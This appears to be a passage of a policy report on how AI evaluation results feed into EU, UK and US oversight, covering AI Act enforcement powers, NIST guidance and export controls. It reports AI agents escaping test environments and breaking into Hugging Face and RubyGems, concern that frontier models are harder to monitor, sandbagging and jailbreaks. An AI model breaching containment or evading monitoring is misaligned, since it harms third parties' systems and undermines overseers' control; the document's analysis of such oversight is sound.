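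The Commission seems to take the matter seriously. An internal list from February 2026 put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This is odd, because the Commission would need those other criteria, which include benchmark results and the number of users, to rely less on compute.

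The Scientific Panel's first tasks don't include the threshold either, although advising on which models pose systemic risk is part of its job. At its meeting of 23 November 2026, the panel planned work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its members can propose further topics, so they could still take up the threshold.

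In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour a definition based on compute. But the department must also say whether the definition still picks out models at the frontier, and after Kaplan's disclosure it will be hard for the department to answer with a simple yes.

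### NIST's draft on measuring uplift

Guidance affects a company's daily work more than a threshold does, because it describes how to do something. On 24 November 2026 the US centre, CAISSI, published a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). For biological weapons, officials often most want to know about uplift, meaning whether a model would help an amateur do something they could not do before. They care less about whether it can pass a biology exam.

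Measuring this requires an experiment with people. Suppose researchers give 200 novices the same harmless laboratory task, 100 with a model and 100 with only a search engine. If 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a doubling of the success rate. The measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. If that group had no search engine, the model would probably look more dangerous than it is, since real attackers can search the web.

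Results also go out of date. A 2025 study by Active Site had novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI, and found little sign that the models of the time helped. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They also found that a 2026 model got right some technical choices that a mid-2025 model had got wrong. A better model might therefore help novices where the older ones failed, though only a new experiment could establish that. Officials reassured by the 2025 study might have concluded instead that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

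NIST's staff write the drafts, and experience with companies shapes them before the public sees them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that a related draft on automated tests, from January 2026, drew on the centre's work with leading American developers. The centre invited comments from evaluators and from people who use their reports, such as procurement staff, and accepted anything from marked-up text to bullet points by email. It did not plan to publish the comments, although public-records law might force it to release them. An outsider would therefore struggle to trace a change in the final text to the company that asked for it.

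The subject of the guidance has changed since the Biden years. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) featured a draft, open for comment until March 2025, on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. The 2026 drafts on benchmarks and uplift cover how to measure a risk, leaving others to decide how to respond. The centre has also published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, so its guidance is not limited to measurement.

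These texts bind no one when they are published, but they can gain legal weight later if someone else refers to them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards, so a developer that ignored NIST's method for uplift studies might have to explain why. A Texas law in force since January 2026 goes further by offering a defence to some companies that follow NIST's risk management framework.

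Courts and buyers can have a similar effect without a new statute. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring warn in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that another voluntary NIST draft could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have done what NIST recommended. Federal buyers could also make good test results a condition of purchase. According to NIST, the centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation during procurement.

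Methods for testing whether the guidance achieves its aims are still new. A 2026 NIST report only outlines a possible way to judge whether an AI standard promotes innovation, reduces harm and earns public trust.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act provided for a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI before the code was written. The Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and gave the AI Office the job of organising a code to set them out in detail. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups rather than writing the text itself. Nearly 1,000 participants joined at the start, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaigners.

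The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took written comments on each. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The workshops can reasonably be defended because developers knew things about training and testing that the chairs needed to learn, but those companies also had a stake in the result. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

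The technical influence is easy to see in the chapter on safety and security, which covers elicitation and sandbagging. Researchers had been arguing about both for only a few years, and a regulator can now question a company about them.

Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. In August 2025 the Commission and the member states judged the code adequate, so signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way and will probably get more questions. The Act also lets the Commission take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

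These consequences became more serious on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawyers already treat the code much like legislation. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a study mainly about one measure of one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule, as a court would with a statute. It also turns the measure's four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) into a detailed checklist.

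The code still has less force than a formal European standard. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, but signing the code doesn't give that presumption. The code is meant to fill the gap until such standards exist, and whoever writes them will probably start from its text.

### The International AI Safety Report

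Scientific reviews influence rules less directly, by changing what legislators regard as established fact. Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international summit.

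About 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report. A core team drafts the chapters, specialists review them, and a panel of advisers comments on the drafts. The advisers are nominated by some thirty governments and by bodies including the EU, the OECD and the UN. The writers decide which feedback to accept, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report can therefore appear faster and include findings that some governments dislike, but no government has to stand by them. UK AISI, a national testing body, provides the secretariat and so does much of the organising.

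The international report makes no policy recommendations, so its influence is hard to separate from that of everything else a legislator reads. In California, however, the way it reached legislators is fairly clear. After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report cited the international report, and the legislature cited the academics' report in the opening findings of SB 53. This shows that the international report's account of the risks reached the people drafting the law, but not that they would have written a different law without it.

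Bengio led the international report while also chairing one of the working groups that wrote the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice. Because he was involved in both, agreement between the two texts is weak evidence that the report persuaded anyone.

### The international network and its joint tests

A network of government evaluation bodies began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States, and it has since removed "safety" from its name. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests in February 2026.

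The network did preparatory work through joint tests, in which several institutes run the same evaluation and compare results. In the first test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes evaluated Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could produce noticeably different scores. The second test covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The third, in 2025, tested agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information and helping with fraud.

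These exercises test the evaluators at least as much as the models. If the institutes in London and Singapore get different results from the same model, a minister needs to know whether the model or the test settings caused the difference. Agreeing on methods would also make it easier for one country to rely on another's results, which matters to smaller institutes that can't test everything themselves.

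The agreed practices also show how national work turns into international guidance. The list came out of a meeting that American staff hosted in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST says the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including its draft on benchmarks. Bringing a written draft gives an institute an advantage over those that bring only opinions. NIST also says openly that its staff will use the network to advocate for American interests.

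Joint tests by two countries can inform a release decision more directly, because they can take place before the release. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it in October 2024, and published their report about four weeks after the launch. If the findings affected the release, they did so through private conversations with the company. The report came too late to help officials outside those conversations with decisions about the release.

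### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates apply through an open call, the Secretary-General proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI developers.

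The panel mainly produces an annual summary of existing research, which has to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It covers only non-military uses of AI. The panel presents its work at a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel has no power to test models or demand information from companies, so it depends on what developers, researchers and national institutes publish.

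The panel's advantage over the International AI Safety Report is that nearly every country had a say in who sits on it. A government with no evaluation body and no seat in the ten-member network may trust the panel more than a report whose secretariat is in London. But an annual summary will always lag behind the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy in November 2026 came only seven months after the first success on UK AISI's small test network. A panel that reported every July would have covered the first result in 2026 and the second only in 2027.

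## How EU law turns technical findings into enforcement

The EU's Scientific Panel, unlike the UN's, can start a process that may end in a fine. Article 90 of the AI Act covers the panel's warnings, Article 91 requests for information, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 corrective measures and Article 101 fines. The Commission doesn't have to take every step. It can request information without a warning from the panel, and it can fine a company for ignoring that request even if the Commission hasn't tested the model.

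### Classification as a systemic-risk model

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to developers of models in the systemic-risk class. Under Article 55, they must evaluate each such model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The developer makes the first technical judgement, because it has to work out how much compute its training run used. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the legal threshold or learning that it will. A developer that contests the presumption of systemic risk can send its evidence with the notification, and AI Office staff then have to assess that evidence.

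The Commission has to make the whole case for designating a model below the threshold. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include benchmark results, user numbers, how autonomously the model can work and which tools it can use. The law presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a wide reach. Autonomy is harder to assess than user numbers, and two competent evaluators could well disagree about it. A company that objects to a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. It can also go to the EU courts, though it will probably have replaced the model by the time they rule.

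### How the Scientific Panel issues an alert

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 for a two-year term, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses members from people who answer an open call. If enough qualified people apply, it must choose one to three from each country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Nationals of those countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

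The membership list published by the European Commission includes 11 people from elsewhere, out of a maximum of 12, among them Canadians, Americans and a Chinese researcher. Most members work in universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat, so the panel relies partly on the office it advises for its administration.

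The panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Members have to judge whether the evidence justifies suspicion, which takes much less evidence than proof. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must support the alert, and its rules of procedure can allow members who don't object to be counted as agreeing.

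Members may need a company's documents before they can decide. If at least 20 members agree, the rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) can ask the AI Office to request the documents, but must show that the task would fail without them. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the company sends, so the other 57 members might vote on an alert without having seen the main evidence.

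Members can also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so this work would apparently be unpaid.

The AI Office has two weeks to act on an alert or close it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start when the information arrives. The office must give reasons when it refuses to request documents for the panel, but the regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. The company has no formal say at this stage but can object later.

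### Asking the company

AI Office staff have to decide what a request for information should cover, and a badly chosen question can get a true but useless answer. If they ask only whether a model passed the company's hacking test, the company can answer no even if the test was poor. Staff can judge the quality of the test if they also ask for the transcripts, the number of runs, the token limit and the safeguards in place.

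The AI Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a company before the Commission sends it a request for information. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The company can ask for more time or argue that the Commission doesn't need everything it asked for. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

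### Getting inside the model

The AI Office can test a model itself if the company's information is not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Act says only that the Commission may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, extending this access to the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), the computers that host it, and tools to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. UK AISI can't require companies to give it any of this access.

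A decision demanding access must specify the means, components, conditions and deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, which could determine whether the test is possible. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. If a company supplied the model at a tenth of the speed, one run could take more than six days, and 12 consecutive runs about 11 weeks. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, but specifying the speed in advance avoids an argument about what "materially" means.

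The Commission can also make the company stop logging the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train the model to do well on them.

If the AI Office lacks the skills for a test, the Commission can appoint independent experts to run it. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or find others through an open call, a standing list or ordinary public procurement. It has to check whether an expert has ties to AI developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they can keep the company's secrets secure.

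The company can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified. The Commission may dismiss the expert over that objection only if it proves the point "manifestly and unequivocally", which few objections will. (The clause cites the wrong paragraph for the company's objections, probably by mistake.) A company with a weaker objection can still raise it when challenging the results.

### Ordering changes

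Article 93 allows the Commission to make a company reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Technical work matters most in law at this step, because AI Office staff have to show that a test result indicates a risk to hospitals, banks and power grids in the EU. The company can dispute every assumption that links the result to that risk. It can argue, for instance, that the test network had no defenders or that its own safeguards would have blocked a real customer.

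The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A recall would achieve little for an open-weight model. Another weakness is that companies can say they have fixed the problem or moved to a different model, according to Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

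Many cases may end in a deal at this point. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promise or gave misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

### Preliminary findings, the file and the fine

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, but annexes that contain only evidence don't count towards the limit, so a company can attach its own test results in full.

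The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company can normally read the other documents on the file unredacted, but may not show them to the company. The company's engineers, who know the model best, therefore can't check the unredacted evidence against it.

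The right of access doesn't cover the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel. The regulation doesn't specify whether transcripts of the AI Office's own tests count as internal. A company accused on the basis of nine successful break-ins would want to see the failed attempts too, and the courts may have to decide whether it has that right.

The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access to a model or ignores a corrective measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million maximum is 30% of turnover.

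The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court doesn't count. The company can appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### From alert to fine in an invented case

Corvane, an invented developer with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, has released a model that outside researchers consider unusually good at hacking.

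| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 34 of the panel's 60 members vote for an alert |
| 12 March | The AI Office asks the panel for the researchers' transcripts |
| 22 March | The transcripts arrive, and the office's two weeks begin |
| 2 April | The Commission asks Corvane for its own test results |
| 30 April | Corvane reports that the model failed in all ten of its runs |
| 1 June | The Commission demands access to the model within three weeks |
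| 31 July | The AI Office and an outside expert finish testing; the model took over a mock network in 9 of 12 runs |
| 15 September | The Commission tells Corvane to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers within a month |
| 15 October | Corvane has applied the limit to new customers only |
| 15 November | The Commission sends its preliminary findings |
| 6 December | Earliest deadline for Corvane's reply |
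| 1 March 2028 | The Commission imposes a fine |

Corvane stopped each of its ten failed runs after two million tokens, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The failures are therefore less reassuring than they look. An AI Office official without the background to notice the low token limit might have closed the case in May.

The maximum fine is €60 million. Corvane would probably pay less, since the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and Corvane partly complied. It could argue that the order didn't clearly cover existing customers, and that a test on an undefended network did not give the Commission a "substantiated" concern.

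The case takes a year. The law fixes only the AI Office's two weeks and the minimum of 21 days for the reply, and officials set the other deadlines or take as long as they need. If open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind at hacking, anyone could download an equally capable one by the time Corvane pays. The fine could still deter other developers, but the order of 15 September matters more for reducing the risk, and it comes six months after the alert.

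In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This requires both a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. If Corvane had assessed its model carefully and reported everything, the Commission might struggle to point to a breach even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

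### The first uses of the powers

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, about three weeks after they took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests for information. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not write to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

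The AI Office's October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were more pointed. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had its own incidents with Claude to explain. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the requests on 9 October.

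On the same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. Its agenda covered the incidents, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. The European Commission says it asked the two companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether any case affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

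Asking about every case was useful because the authorities had not heard about all of them. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged one that OpenAI had not reported. In May, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library for the Ruby programming language. The Act required OpenAI to report this.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, when the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions the panel's questions but no alert. For incidents that were already public, the panel could influence the inquiry by suggesting questions, without the 31 votes needed for an alert. An alert would be more useful for a danger that the AI Office had missed or preferred not to investigate.

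Formal proceedings may come next. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Opening proceedings would signal that the Commission is considering a fine, but would add little to its investigative powers, which it can already use.

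Some of the Act's supporters want the Commission to go further. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. An open letter from three civil-society groups, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to check what companies say about their compute and test results. At present the most demanding duties rest largely on companies' own declarations. (The size of the AI Office's staff is a separate problem.)

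### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to the break-ins because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their developers place them on the market or put them into service. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the AI Office can act on the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as the first test of how far the Act reaches.

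The companies have a good textual argument. The AI Act is largely product legislation, as the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares, and its central concepts concern products that a company puts on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. Legislators could have explicitly included experiments inside a laboratory if they had wanted to regulate them. A broad reading might also discourage the tests the Act is supposed to encourage, since a company that tests its models rigorously is more likely to have an accident.

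The Commission says that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk cover a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. Its 2025 guidelines treat later versions from the same run as the same model. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but don't create duties by themselves, also say that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This reading makes practical sense because assessing risks only from release day is too late, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers does the same damage whether or not it is for sale.

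The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacked Hugging Face was acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test. The Act could therefore be read to cover a company that planned a trial on real networks but not one that lost control of its agents, though that would be an odd result.

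The model's history may matter more than any of these arguments. The exclusion covers only activity before release, so it doesn't apply if a company was testing a model it had already released. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's technical report gives the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in to a research model that the company used only internally, and argues that the Act may cover unreleased models too. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, has made the related argument that a company using a system internally may already have put it into service. On that view, a model that writes code for the company's engineers every day would fall under the Act, while one that existed only in experiments probably would not.

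The companies' reading of Article 2(8) seems the plainer one for a model that never left the laboratory. The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on how the companies manage the risks of models they have already released. It could then use a break-in as evidence of poor risk management without having to treat the test itself as the offence. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, which suggests that the Commission may be considering this approach.

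Incident reports raise the same problem of scope. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026), co-written by a member of the Scientific Panel, argues that the Act required this report but warns that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI's report doesn't settle the dispute over scope, since a cautious company might report an incident even if it doubted that the law applied. The Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm act legal.

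Timing may give OpenAI another defence. The duties on systemic-risk models have applied since August 2025, but Article 101, which allows fines, took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that a fine for what happened in July would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that the failure was weak risk management that continued into August or later. To make that argument, it would need to know what OpenAI changed after the incident and when, and it has asked about both.

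## How findings reach decisions in Britain and the United States

Under EU law, a warning in Corvane's case could lead to a fine. Britain and the United States have no general statute that obliges a company, a minister or an agency to act on what government evaluators find. The Commons committee confirmed in November 2026 that Britain still had no legal framework for frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for legislators, listed compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider. Two months later, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted that Congress had not defined what counts as an AI incident.

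Findings reach decision-makers instead through voluntary testing agreements, private briefings, people who hold two posts at once, and agencies whose powers exist for other purposes. These channels can be fast: in June 2026, action through one of them took two of the world's most capable models off the market in one evening. Outsiders still can't tell how much the government's own tests contributed.

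### UK AISI's routes to developers, agencies and ministers

Findings affect decisions most directly when testers report them to the developer. UK AISI's testers look for ways around a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model answers questions it should refuse. They tell the company what they found, and it can change its filters and ask them to try again. The company has good reason to cooperate, because someone who wants to misuse the model might find the same weakness after launch.

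Some of this work appears in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and neither listed any from the American centre. In an earlier account, from September 2025, OpenAI credited both bodies, UK AISI with more than a dozen vulnerability reports and the American centre with two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day.

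These counts are a rough guide at best. The developer decides what goes into the card, which might never mention a flaw that government testers found in a classified setting. Readers can also seldom tell from a card how serious each flaw was, or whether the company left others unfixed.

Findings about hacking also go to the NCSC, which turned the Zero Energy results into advice for organisations. But UK AISI published those results only after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Businesses that relied on published advice therefore learned what the model could do after OpenAI's customers had access to it, though only to the version with safeguards. The NCSC may have privately warned the operators of critical services before then.

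British regulators can act on a finding when it concerns a field they already supervise. If UK AISI showed that a model could break into payment systems, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority could require banks to show that their most important services would survive such an attack. The two regulators could do nothing about the model itself, and probably no regulator would require the same of a small manufacturer.

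Some staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) connect it to ministers and the intelligence services. When Transformer compared the two countries in July 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, had become the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute also lists staff who came from the Prime Minister's office and the national security community. With people in these posts, a worrying result can reach ministers without passing through several layers of officials, each of whom might soften it. But outsiders cannot tell what an adviser told the Prime Minister, and the connection lasts only as long as that person keeps both jobs.

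The clearest political response so far came from Burnham, after the institute's warning letter of November 2026. The letter probably influenced his four principles and the plan for international standards, though he may have settled on both before it arrived. Neither the principles nor the plan requires developers to change or delay anything. Ministers have no power to halt a deployment, so if the letter had persuaded them that a particular model was too dangerous, they could only have asked its developer to wait.

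### The American testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Trump administration had already renegotiated the centre's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its own directives, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026).

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new agreements let the centre test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which probably helps findings reach those agencies, since officials who help run a test learn the result directly. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations,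 some of them on models not yet released to the public.

The agreements specify what the centre can examine but not what happens after it does so. No company is publicly known to have promised to hold back a release because of a bad result, though the public now has less information about the agreements than it did. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

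### Who the June order put in charge

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gives three departments the lead on frontier models. They are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST. Commerce houses the government's AI testers but has only an advisory role.

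The order required the three departments to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting a list of officials that doesn't include NIST. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. That draft also left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation.

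It makes sense to involve the NSA, which knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks and can handle secrets that a standards agency can't. But the order covers only hacking, so it wouldn't determine who should be told if CAISI found that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous biological virus. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the two bodies work together. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, he also asked the White House to let it publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

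The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review the "legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. That may slightly overstate the limit, because President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their safety test results. The June order also preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

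### The Mythos and Fable decision

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, which the company had just released. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to sensitive technology inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

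The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law lets the government decide who may use a model.

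The government gave differing reasons for the export controls. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited possible misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, which it considered minor and common to other models. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A company that wants its model back on the market needs to know which of these problems to solve.

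CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the letter, and Chris Fall, who led the centre, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. It describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the President, including Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, the former AI czar. Lutnick, who signed the letter, appears to have had less influence.

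In the official account, the evaluators played a larger part. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026), but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, handled assessments. He added that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

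Both accounts could be true. CAISI may have given an accurate assessment to people who then argued, for their own reasons, about what to do. Political leaders are entitled to make that judgement. But the government published neither the assessment nor the letter, so Congress can't check whether the decision followed from the evidence, went beyond it or ignored it.

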